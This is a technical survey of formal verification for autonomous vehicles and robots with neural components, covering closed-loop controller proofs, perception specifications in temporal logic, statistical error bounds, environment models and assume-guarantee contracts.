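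VerticalCAS, which uses nine small networks to give pilots climb and descent advice, shows how a closed-loop specification can differ from the real requirement. A descending aircraft starts about 130 ft above an intruder, and the property requires the two to stay at least 100 ft apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove the property for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. But the aircraft don't meet horizontally until 25 seconds after the start, so a violation in the first ten seconds is not a near miss, and a proof for those ten seconds doesn't cover the moment when they pass.

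Verification is difficult to scale, even for small networks. For a drone with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 units, CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach divided the initial states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only for a set of initial states one hundredth as wide in each direction. No tool could prove that a spacecraft approaching another stays under its speed limit, although simulations suggest that it does. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025.

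The result also depends on how the model treats timing. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range on time when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and in that model the same controller fails. An engineer who used the wrong timing model would get the wrong answer about the real machine, even with a correct tool.

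### Training a network so that a proof exists

Developers can plan for verification during training. One ARCH-COMP benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must drive around an obstacle to a goal. Researchers trained one in the standard way, on single points, and the other on sets of states, so that it learned to behave similarly across each set. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. JuliaReach could verify only the one trained on sets.

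Another approach restricts what the network can do. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, a component called a shield blocks unsafe actions during training and after deployment. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic and builds a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm then finds the safe states, from which some sequence of actions can keep the rule satisfied, and the shield rejects any action that could lead out of them. For the shuttle, a shield could permit acceleration only when the distance check from the hybrid proof succeeds.

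As with ModelPlex, the network can then propose anything. But the guarantee is only as good as the model of the surroundings, and Farrell and colleagues consider it a current challenge to produce correct and useful models of this kind. Monitors that switch to a backup controller are similar to shields. Farrell and colleagues also describe work that builds logical constraints into the training of deep networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic and the constraints it can express are limited.

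Networks can also help to find proofs. Finding a barrier certificate by hand is hard for complicated machines, but a second network can learn a candidate that labels states safe or unsafe. A verifier then checks, over the entire range of states, that every state labelled safe satisfies the constraints and that the controller never takes the machine from a state labelled safe to one labelled unsafe. If the check fails, the counterexample can go into the training data.

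The cersyve benchmark tests this. Each control task comes with two certificates, one from initial training and one that was then fine-tuned. The competition's 12 questions produced six proofs and six violations, as one would expect if fine-tuning makes the certificates valid. In the similar benchmark on drone stability, the best tools settled all 80 questions, proving 68. To keep the arithmetic simple, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network that approximates them. The proofs therefore hold for the approximation, and someone would still have to bound its error before applying them to the equations, let alone to a real drone.

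### End-to-end driving and vision-language-action models

All of these successes depend on the network having a limited job between other components. In end-to-end driving, which companies including Tesla and Wayve have adopted, a single network, or several trained together, instead turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering commands. One advantage is that an end-to-end network could use a partial cue, such as a half-hidden foot behind a van, to slow down early. A detector that must report "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" throws that information away.

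Vision-language-action models extend the idea to robots in general. They take images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movements. Most build on large models trained on text and pictures from the internet. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters and outputs seven numbers at each step to move, rotate and open or close a gripper. Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that NVIDIA developed in 2025, has about 10 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning along with a planned path.

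These models have fewer variables that a specification can refer to. In a conventional shuttle, engineers can prove that the planner requests a stop whenever the detector reports a pedestrian within 12 m. An end-to-end network may have no variable that means "pedestrian detected", so even Ingrand's modest property about stopping for a detected obstacle cannot be stated. Developers often add outputs that show detected objects or a map of free space, which help with training and debugging. But the network computes both these outputs and the path from the same internal numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic forces the path to avoid the objects shown. Similarly, a model that writes out its reasoning can write "yielding to the cyclist" and output a path that doesn't yield, although training can make this rarer.

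The instruction is a further difficulty, because a robot that accepts any English sentence has to handle many requests that are hard even to define. Farrell and colleagues give the example "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate".

Size is a separate obstacle. Alpamayo-R1 is about 70 times as large as VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition. The small image-classifying transformers are a more relevant comparison, since these robot models are mostly transformers too. OpenVLA has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger of those transformers, and the best credible result there was answering 62% of questions about changes of one brightness step. Closed-loop analysis is even further behind, with a limit of 1,000 units. Many of the robot models also use random numbers to generate their actions, so a verifier would have to consider every possible draw or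 settle for a probability.

Verifiers are improving quickly, and in 2026 the NeuralSAT team published a first step towards handling large GPT models. AI may well speed up this progress, as Vibecheck suggests. But a verifier that could handle 10 billion parameters would still need a property to check, and for a network that goes from pixels to steering, the properties available now are mostly about robustness. Checking the outputs is more promising. A planned path is a list of positions and speeds, so a separate program can check each path for excessive acceleration or for collisions with obstacles that other sensors detect. Neither check requires a proof about the network, but the collision check relies on those sensors and their software to find the obstacles.

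## Perception: the missing specification

Before any program can check a path for collisions, perception software has to find the obstacles. "Detect every pedestrian" sounds like a clear specification for that software. Written as a formula, the rule is that for every image I,

pedestrian(I) → the detector's output for I includes a pedestrian

The right-hand side has an exact meaning because the output is a list of labelled boxes, but developers lack the formula over pixels needed for the left-hand side. That formula would have to cover people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden by a van, and anyone who found it could use it in the shuttle in place of the neural network.

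*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes this as a grounding problem. A language such as first-order logic needs a vocabulary of objects and relations, and an array of pixels doesn't supply one. The paper proposes accepting more kinds of specification, provided they have a formal meaning. Its example is the Deformable Part Model, an older kind of pedestrian detector that looks for body parts in a plausible arrangement. People can read and criticise the model, but part of it is still learned from training examples, so it has the same gaps as those examples.

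The pixels don't always determine the correct output. A person standing in front of a bus and a life-size photograph of a person on the side of the bus can produce the same image. A better rule would refer to the street: "if a person stands within 20 m of the shuttle and nothing hides them, the output includes a box around them." An engineer can test this with a tape measure. To prove that the rule holds and use it in a proof about stopping, the engineer also needs an exact definition of a correct output, a model of how a street becomes an array of pixels, and a limit on the errors that the rest of the shuttle can tolerate.

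### Rules about detected objects

Correct outputs are the easiest part to formalise, because a detector's output is already symbolic. For each video frame, the detector lists objects, each with a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box. A tracker then gives each object an ID that should stay the same from frame to frame.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) adds variables for these objects to temporal logic. An example from Skysong Innovations, a university technology-transfer office, concerns cyclists:

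always, for every object x: (class(x) = cyclist and confidence(x) > 0.7) → confidence(x) ≥ 0.6 for the next 5 frames

This rule compares the detector's output only with its later output, so a program can check it without any record of whether there really was a cyclist. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* demonstrates TQTL on two popular detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and compares the results.

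Consistency over time matters because planning depends on it. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, point out that several sensors had detected her, but the perception software kept changing its classification of her, so the car could not predict her path. They found a milder case in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The object detector SqueezeDet labels the same person a cyclist, then a pedestrian, then a cyclist again within a tenth of a second. A score that counts correct labels frame by frame would record one wrong frame but not the switching between classes.

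TQTL cannot refer to where the boxes are. Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL) adds their areas and overlaps. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, use it to require that an object's box overlap its box in the previous frame:

area(box(x) now ∩ box(x) before) ≥ 0.3 × area(box(x) now)

Even this is tricky to express in the full logic. The published formula requires that some object y in the previous frame satisfy the condition "if y is x, the boxes overlap". Any y other than x satisfies this condition automatically, so the formula hardly constrains a scene with several objects. Requiring every y to satisfy the condition would fix the problem.

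Their other rule is that any object detected away from the edges of the image with confidence above 0.8 must also have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can break this rule even when the detector is working correctly. If the detector permanently loses a pedestrian, the loss never breaks the rule, because the rule applies only to objects detected in the current frame.

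Balakrishnan's team tested both rules on a YOLO detector in the driving simulator CARLA, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. With ten objects in view, each check took about 0.6 ms per frame, which is fast enough for a moving vehicle. The team reported only these computing times, so the test doesn't show how often the detector broke the rules or whether it broke them in dangerous situations.

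Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a richer language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, that can handle vanishing objects. One of its rules is roughly

always, for every object x: (x has high confidence, is far from the image's edges and is missing from the next frame) → another object's box overlaps x's box

An object that disappears from the middle of the image should be behind something else. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to KITTI's own labels, which researchers treat as ground truth, instead of a detector's output. They found inconsistent labelling of "largely occluded" objects in 17 of the 21 sequences.

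All these rules begin "for every object", which means every object that the detector reports. A detector that never reports anything satisfies them all.

Catching missed objects requires a comparison with the truth. *USC* (2022) gives a rule of this kind for detectors that output 3D boxes. Seen from the vehicle, the predicted box must cover the whole of the true box, and its front must be no further away:

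true box ⊆ predicted box (in the image), and predicted distance ≤ true distance

The rule ignores errors at the back of an object, because the vehicle would hit the front. It also treats distance errors differently depending on their direction, because a box that is a metre too close makes the shuttle stop early, while one that is a metre too far away could cause a collision. But the rule covers only single frames, so it doesn't catch a wrong speed estimate that leads the planner into a collision a moment later. It also needs the true box, which engineers have for labelled recordings but not on the road.

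A network verifier can use the detector's output on the original image in place of a human label. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with a simplified YOLO network that outputs 845 candidate boxes for each small image. The verifier must show that at least one box still detects the same object with enough confidence for every pixel change within a fixed bound. As with other robustness properties, a proof doesn't help if the network missed a pedestrian in the original image.

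### Scene graphs

Many traffic rules concern relationships, such as who is behind whom. A scene graph has a node for each car, bicycle or lane and an edge for each relationship. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, combine scene graphs with temporal logic. Their rule for overtaking a bicycle is

(behind bike and at a safe distance and eventually in front of bike) → next (safe distance until in front of bike)

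Formulas like this can cover a lot of traffic law. In earlier work, researchers expressed 110 of the 114 applicable rules in Virginia's chapter on traffic regulation. But a single formula can have gaps. If a car hits the bicycle from behind and stops there, it never gets in front of the bicycle, so the left-hand side is false and the formula counts as satisfied. Engineers need a separate rule to forbid the collision.

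STADA uses the formulas to generate simulator tests. It works out the ways a rule's left-hand side could become true, then places vehicles and chooses routes to bring each one about. Of the 15 physically possible ways for the rules in the evaluation, STADA's tests produced 12 (80%) with each of two driving programs. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random as a simpler baseline, produced five. No method tested overtaking a car in the opposite lane, because neither driving program performs that maneuver.

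The 80% measures how many situations the tests reached, not how well the vehicles behaved in them. All the tests took place in clear weather at noon. The scene graphs came from the simulator, which has the position of every object, whereas a real vehicle has to build its graph from sensor data.

In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) tried this on 850 real 15-second recordings. They used temporal logic to find moments when the car followed another vehicle or when one cut in from the right. They scored the results with F1, which reaches 1 when a method finds every event and reports no false ones. With graphs from the camera alone, F1 was 0.24 for following within 30 m and 0.33 for cut-ins. Adding positions, speeds and a detailed map raised the scores to 0.61 and 0.86, but the positions and speeds came from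 the dataset's annotations, which a car doesn't have while driving.

Many of the remaining errors came from tracking. If the tracker gives a car a new ID halfway through a manoeuvre, the formula treats it as two cars, neither of which completes the manoeuvre. The software also often found a real event but attributed it to the wrong car. When Ramdhan and colleagues ignored which car an event was attributed to, the score for "following" events rose from 0.61 to 0.80.

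### Requirements with probabilities

Few engineers expect a detector to be right every time, so a realistic requirement often includes a probability. NASA's requirements tool, FRET, lets engineers write in restricted English and translates the result into logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended it to probabilities. One example, from the aerospace company RTX, concerns runway incursions, when something is on the runway that shouldn't be:

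always (incursion → P > 0.9999 [detected within 10 time steps])

The extended tool could express 334 of the 391 requirements that the team collected, including all 21 from RTX's perception system for taxiing, take-off and landing. This tests only the language, so it doesn't show whether any detector meets its requirements. Writing requirements formally can also expose mistakes in the English. The formal version of a similar RTX requirement has a detection probability of 0.9999, but the English version has "greater than 0.99%", which a detector that missed 99 out of 100 incursions would satisfy.

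In the formula, "incursion" means an actual incursion, whether or not the detector reports it. To check the requirement, engineers need labelled tests or a probabilistic model of the system. RTX used a probabilistic model. In flight, the aircraft has no independent record of the incursions its detector missed.

### Specifying with pictures

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid the need for named objects. They use a pretrained network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. An engineer supplies reference images of a condition, such as a gripper that isn't holding anything. The condition counts as true if the current embedding z is close enough to the embedding g of at least one reference image:

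smallest distance ‖z − g‖ ≤ ε

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) combines these conditions with operators like "always" and "until". In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth distance exceeds ε, so the rule "always not holding" fails at that frame, where the gripper has grasped the object.

In a simple simulated driving task, the F1 score for detecting single conditions was between 0.80 and 0.85. On recordings of real robot arms it averaged 0.81, and the monitor got the order of the steps right in four of five recordings. A vision-language model that judged the same steps scored only 0.39, but it was a small model from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

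ETL needs no labels during operation, but engineers need labelled runs to choose ε. The meaning of a condition also depends on the network that makes the embeddings. "Near the obstacle" means "similar to these pictures in this network's embeddings". Kapoor and colleagues found that monitoring gets worse when different conditions have similar embeddings.

### How a street becomes an image

Proving that a detector finds real pedestrians requires a model of how positions, lighting, clothing and other factors produce an image. The simplest models use camera geometry. If a camera's focal length is f pixels, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image. If f is 1,000, a person 1.7 m tall appears 142 pixels tall at 12 m and 71 at 24 m.

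In 2022, Ulices Santa Cruz and Yasser Shoukry used this geometry to verify a network that lands an aircraft by camera. They wrote the camera's equations as network layers with hand-set weights and placed them in front of the controller, so that an ordinary network verifier could analyse both together. The method suits runways, which have simple shapes and standard markings. For a pedestrian, the equations determine where the edge of a coat appears in the image, but not the coat's colour, the shadows on it or the glare from a wet road.

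Developers train a generative network on pictures to produce a plausible image for any given position, with a few extra inputs, called latent variables, representing everything else that can vary in the image. They then connect its output to the perception network. The combined network has a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels, which makes it much easier to verify.

Abstract rendering, which researchers at the University of Illinois introduced in 2025, uses a 3D model of a scene to bound the value of every pixel over a range of camera positions. If the shuttle's camera could be up to 10 cm to either side of its expected position, the edge of a coat 12 m away could shift by about 8 pixels (1,000 × 0.1/12) in either direction. Each pixel in that band could then show either the coat or the wall behind it. A verifier that treats the pixels as independent also checks speckled images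 that no camera position could produce, which can cause false alarms. The bounds cover every view of the modelled scene within the range, but they don't account for people missing from the 3D model.

### TaxiNet

Boeing's TaxiNet, a research neural network for taxiing aircraft, has become a popular test of these ideas. It takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A simple control rule then steers the aircraft back towards the line. The requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway is easy to specify because it concerns the aircraft's position, but the images are difficult to model.

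In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a generative model on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane, shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels. The model's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, its heading and two latent variables. They connected the model to a small perception network, divided the possible distances and headings into cells, and bounded the steering commands for each cell. From these bounds they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next, and proved that it stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

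The proof covers every image that the generative model can produce, and no others. If no training image contained snow or a parked truck, the proof probably doesn't cover images that do. Katz and colleagues measured how well the generated images covered the simulator's images, but the result is a statistical estimate, so the guarantee about the simulated aircraft depends partly on that estimate. Applying the guarantee to a real aircraft would also require evidence that X-Plane's images resemble those from the aircraft's camera.

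Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues later studied a similar system without modelling images. They ran the network on labelled pictures and counted how often each true position led to each estimate. They used these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the taxiing aircraft, with confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of pictures. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway.

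This method works for a network of any size, because the network's internal arithmetic doesn't appear in the model. But its result depends on the pictures being representative, and it assumes that each error is independent of earlier errors, given the aircraft's current state. If a shadow across the centreline causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next.

### What the vehicle can tolerate

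A perception contract limits perception errors tightly enough that engineers can prove the rest of the system safe. Suppose the shuttle is d metres to the right of its lane's centre, perception estimates this as d̂, and the controller moves the shuttle sideways at a rate of −k × d̂, where k is positive. If the estimate is always within 0.5 m of the truth, then d̂ has the same sign as d whenever the shuttle is more than 0.5 m from the centre, so the controller moves it back towards the centre. A shuttle that starts within 0.5 m of the centre therefore stays within 0.5 m of it.

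The proof works with an even weaker contract. At 0.5 m from the centre, perception only has to avoid placing the shuttle on the wrong side of the line, and closer in, larger errors are harmless if they are brief. Engineers can therefore derive the contract from what the controller needs instead of demanding accuracy everywhere.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) argues for replacing the network during verification with an abstraction that is intelligible, safe and precise. Safety and precision conflict to some extent, because a contract that allows larger errors is more likely to hold on a dark, wet road but makes the proof about the vehicle harder. Someone also has to show that the network meets the contract, usually by testing it on labelled images.

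Those tests have to measure how many frames the detector misses in a row. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15.5 m in front of the shuttle, whose detector processes ten frames a second. The shuttle needs 12 m to stop once the detector reports the pedestrian, and it travels 0.8 m per frame. Four missed frames leave 12.3 m, which is enough, but five leave only 11.5 m. The contract should therefore forbid five misses in a row.

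Whether a detector that misses pedestrians in 10% of frames is good enough depends partly on how the misses are correlated. If they are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If they are fully correlated, for example because the detector never sees one pedestrian in ten, the chance is 0.1. In an intermediate case, where each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066. All three detectors have the same accuracy per frame, but the chance of a dangerous five-frame gap differs by a factor of up to 10,000.

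Real misses tend to be correlated because consecutive images are similar. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that detectors frequently miss objects in consecutive frames. *USC* notes that an occasional missed frame is acceptable if a tracker still has a record of the object, but a tracker will have no record of a person the detector has never found.

### Statistical error bounds

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) builds such test results into temporal logic. It adds a basic statement that the chance of a failed detection on the next input is below ε, with confidence at least δ, and uses that statement to derive statistical guarantees for the whole system.

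If n independent tests produce no failures, engineers can make this statement when

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 1 − δ

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε independent tests without a failure. RTX's requirement allows at most one missed incursion in 10,000, so confirming it by testing takes about 30,000 incursions without a miss. A failure rate below one in a million would take about three million tests. A hundred frames of the same pedestrian aren't a hundred independent tests, so for the shuttle it makes more sense to count encounters with pedestrians than frames.

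Simulation can supply many encounters. *Statistical Model Checking Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Laugier, Legay and Simonin) checks temporal properties over many simulated runs and estimates how often they hold. However, the resulting error rates apply to simulated images, which may be easier or harder than real ones.

Conformal prediction provides an error margin that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers want a margin for the shuttle's estimates of distance to pedestrians. They record n labelled encounters, find the largest error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability of α, the margin is the k-th error in the list, where

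k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

With 99 encounters and α = 0.1, k is 90. The guarantee assumes that the new encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the 100 encounters were equally likely to occur in any order. The new encounter's largest error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 90%. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, and it allows for correlation between frames because it uses the largest error in each encounter.

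Kapoor and colleagues use the same method to choose ε in ETL. In the simulated driving task, this raised the share of real events the monitor caught from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 87% to 79%. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies conformal prediction to a detector's bounding boxes. Adding a margin around a box can protect a pedestrian whose position is slightly wrong, but it can't protect one the detector missed, because there is no box to enlarge.

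The exchangeability assumption is demanding for vehicles. Encounters in July aren't exchangeable with those in December, when it gets dark early and people wear different clothes. The guarantee is also an average, so a 90% success rate overall could include a much lower rate for people in wheelchairs. α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a one-in-a-million guarantee needs about a million labelled encounters.

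### Whether partial specifications are enough

Some researchers think perception can only be assured statistically, and the missing definition of a pedestrian is a strong argument for their view. Others put more weight on partial specifications, since a vehicle can be safe without perceiving everything correctly. The software in the Tempe crash didn't need to classify the object as a pedestrian or a cyclist to detect that something was in the road. A rule to brake for any solid object in the path would not have depended on the class.

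Engineers can write a rule like that in terms of lidar points, so that the vehicle stops if enough of them lie above the road surface within the next 16 m. This independent obstacle check could work well for a slow shuttle, although the shuttle would sometimes stop for a plastic bag. The check is less suitable for a car on a motorway, which needs to identify obstacles much further away, where the lidar may return only a few points from a person. It also doesn't help the shuttle predict whether somebody on the pavement is about to step into the road.

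Consistency rules are even weaker, and no number of them can show that the shuttle will stop for a pedestrian. The statistical view is therefore right that any safety argument that relies on a learned detector to find people needs statistical evidence of how often the detector misses them.

But statistical testing also requires a specification of what counts as a failure. The usual choice, a wrong answer in a single frame, is a poor guide to whether the shuttle can stop. "Five missed frames in a row within 15.5 m" is a partial specification, and it makes the test results far more useful. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), calls the lack of usable, unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

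Consistency rules can also help engineers tell when their statistics are out of date. If objects flicker between classes much more often in the first snow of winter, engineers have a good reason to distrust a miss rate measured in July, even before anyone has labelled the new images.

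## Environment models and contracts between components

The guarantees described so far all depend on the surroundings. A detector's miss rate in July may not hold in December. The shuttle's braking proof depends on the road's grip, the bound on its reaction time depends on how crowded the street is, and the check of the cruise-control network depends on how gently the car in front brakes. To prove anything about a shuttle on a street, engineers therefore need to model both the street and the shuttle.

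Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, note that formal models of robots often ignore the environment or assume that it is static and known in advance. Other models reduce the environment to a few facts from the sensors, such as "obstacle ahead", but do not establish whether the sensors are right.

### Ways to model a street

The simplest environment model with moving objects is a nondeterministic automaton. A pedestrian might have three states (on the pavement, stepping out, in the lane) and be able to change state at any time. A model checker tries every possible timing, so a proof covers unlikely sequences as well as common ones. But these sequences always include one where a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead of the shuttle, and no software can pass that test. The automaton also leaves out anything its states don't represent, such as a cyclist falling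 over.

Engineers exclude the impossible cases by putting bounds on what other people do, as RSS does for braking. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists assumptions that developers should consider in safety models for automated driving, but lets them choose the values. Researchers in Munich use such bounds to compute every position that another road user could reach in the next few seconds. They first assume that everyone obeys traffic rules, then drop a rule for anyone who breaks it. A model doesn't cover people who exceed its bounds. With a limit of 1.5 m/s, for example, it leaves out a child who runs at 4 m/s and covers 10 m while the shuttle stops.

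A probabilistic automaton assigns a probability to each change of state. Suppose the shuttle passes 1,000 people a day, each steps into its path with probability 1 in 100,000, and the shuttle fails to stop for one in 100 of those who do. It would then hit someone about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. Probabilistic model checkers do the same kind of calculation for systems with millions of states. The calculation here treats each person's behavior as independent, although a child who runs into the road is often following another child.

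Scenario languages describe a family of situations in a few lines. The best known is Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and others introduced in 2019. In simplified notation, a scenario for the shuttle might be

```
shuttle   travelling at 8 m/s
van       parked at the kerb, 10 to 30 m ahead
person    behind the van, walking out at 0.8 to 2 m/s
require   the shuttle cannot see the person at the start
```

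Software draws random scenes that fit the description and runs them in a simulator. This is a good way to find failures that nobody would have set up by hand. However, testing any finite number of scenes doesn't prove the system correct, and the scenes never include anything the scenario's author left out.

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the surroundings instead of describing what happens in them. The automotive definition that Leahy and colleagues quote covers weather, geography, time of day and the characteristics of the road. ISO 34503, from 2023, provides a common vocabulary for these. A formal ODD turns them into a condition that a program can evaluate:

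daylight and (speed limit ≤ 30 km/h) and (available braking ≥ 4 m/s²)

The shuttle can check most of this condition with a clock and a map, but it can't measure the available braking until it brakes. The condition also doesn't describe how people behave in daylight on a 30 km/h road, so a proof still needs one of the other models. Vehicles also leave their ODDs, for example when it starts to rain mid-trip. Leahy and colleagues want ODDs for other kinds of robot too, but a robot in people's homes faces more varied conditions than a car on a road.

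### How wrong the models are

In a 2021 talk, Michael Fisher of the University of Manchester said that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and added, "Crucially, we don't know how wrong." He argued that even small errors in the model can have huge effects when the feedback controller is complex, such as one trained by deep reinforcement learning. He therefore considers evidence from probabilistic models weak.

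Engineers can calculate how wrong the model can be before the conclusion changes. If the requirement is to hit no more than one person in ten years, the shuttle still meets it when people step out 2.7 times as often as the model assumes. But outside a school they might step out ten times as often, and then the shuttle would hit someone about every three years. Engineers can also give each probability a range and have the model checker find the worst case within the ranges. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because they still have to choose the ranges.

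Another reply is to check the model during operation, as the monitor in the cruise-control study did. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis et al., 2021) reports that combining such monitors with model checking gives stronger assurance in a changing environment. Monitoring works better for bounds than for probabilities. A single running child disproves the assumption that pedestrians move no faster than 1.5 m/s, but it would take many observations to show that one person in 10,000 steps out rather than one in 100,000.

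Fisher proposes relying less on such models. He would leave decisions to a symbolic agent, because engineers can verify its reasoning whatever the probabilities are, and combine formal verification with simulation and physical tests. Researchers in Bristol tried this combination on a robot that hands table legs to a person, and used the results from each method to help correct the others. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. For example, a simulator and a formal model can both leave out the running child.

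The objection seems strongest for learned controllers, because training can exploit any error in the model. It is weaker for a simple calculation like the shuttle's, where doubling one probability only doubles the result, though someone still has to go to the school and count.

### The reality gap

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, defines the reality gap as the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world. Even a crude model can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot that had 33 bugs in field tests, all but one of which could also occur in a low-fidelity simulation. However, reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering it, and these were faults in the robot's software, which a simulator runs unchanged.

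Cardoso and colleagues report that engineers had formally verified Robonaut 2, NASA's humanoid robot on the International Space Station, but once it was on the station, its controller couldn't distinguish a problem with the joint sensors from high torque. The control system froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston. Other researchers later built monitors that could tell such faults apart and tested them on Robonaut 2 hardware.

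After a failure, it can be hard to tell whether the specification or the model of the environment was wrong, and correcting one would not correct the other. Redfield's *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* lists how to tell them apart as an open question. If the shuttle hits a cyclist who rides off the pavement, the specification may have mentioned only pedestrians, or it may have included cyclists but the model had them moving at walking speed.

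### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assumptions about the surroundings are easier to manage if each component has its own. A contract states what a component guarantees, given what it may assume about its inputs and surroundings. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, give a rule for joining two contracts when the output of one component is the input of the next:

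1. If A₁ holds, the first component eventually delivers G₁.
2. If A₂ holds, the second component eventually delivers G₂.
3. G₁ implies A₂.
4. Therefore, if A₁ holds, the second component eventually delivers G₂.

The third line matters most because mismatches between components appear there. One example is an inspection robot with a detector that reports obstacles, a planner that produces obstacle-free plans and an agent that picks the shortest plan. The planner and the agent were verified formally, but the detector was only tested, since it might contain a learned component. The conclusion that the robot will choose a clear path therefore depends on the quality of the detector's tests.

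For the shuttle, "eventually" is too weak, because a shuttle that brakes eventually may already have hit someone. Its contracts need numbers:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight; the pedestrian is in view | Reports the pedestrian at distance D or more, with an error of at most 1 m |
| Functional modules | No task overruns its period | Sends a brake command within 0.26 s |
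| Brakes | The road allows 4 m/s² | Engage within 0.24 s, then stop the shuttle in 8 m |

The 0.26 s comes from the timing bound for the shuttle's software and the 8 m from the braking proof. At speed v, with total latency t, braking rate b and range error e, the detector must work at

D = vt + v²/(2b) + e = 8 × 0.5 + 8 + 1 = 13 m

The last metre is necessary because the shuttle decides when to brake from an estimated distance, which may be a metre too long.

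A better guarantee from one component relaxes the specification of another. If the engineers fitted brakes that engage almost instantly, the only delay left would be the software's 0.26 s, and D would fall to about 11.1 m. For the pedestrian who steps out 15.5 m ahead, a detector running at ten frames a second can miss three frames in a row if D is 13 m, and five if D is 11.1 m. If it misses 10% of frames independently, the chance of exceeding that limit falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance falls only from 7.3% to 5.9%, so the engineers would do better to work on the detector.

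The ODD can also relax a specification. On a wet road that limits braking to 2 m/s², a shuttle at 8 m/s needs D = 21 m. At 6 m/s it needs 3 + 9 + 1 = 13 m, so the same detector is good enough if the shuttle slows down in the rain.

Together, the contracts imply that the shuttle stops in time for a stationary pedestrian if it stays in its ODD and nobody enters its path less than 13 m ahead. No component can guarantee the last condition, which is an assumption about people, so engineers have to justify it with evidence about the route or choose a lower speed.

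Circular contracts need extra care. On Minnie, the lidar module uses position estimates to correct its scans. If the localisation module used those scans to estimate the position, each module could guarantee a correct output only by assuming that the other's was correct. Both contracts would then hold even if both outputs were wrong. The usual remedy is induction over time, which requires proving that both outputs are correct at the start and that each is correct at every later step if the other was correct one step earlier.

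### Two simulated rovers

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) used a different tool for each part of a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. An agent chooses which of four places the rover visits and skips any with too much radiation. Using a model checker for agent programs, the team proved that whenever the rover sets out for a place, it eventually believes it has arrived. They also modelled how the agent responds to its surroundings in the program verifier Dafny, and proved that in this model the rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready. They used the process algebra CSP to check messages between the programs. Runtime monitors checked assumptions from the Dafny model, such as that wind speed is never negative.

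The team did not combine these results into a proof about the whole rover, and left linking the results for future work. The monitors connected the Dafny model to the simulator, but not to actual conditions on Mars.

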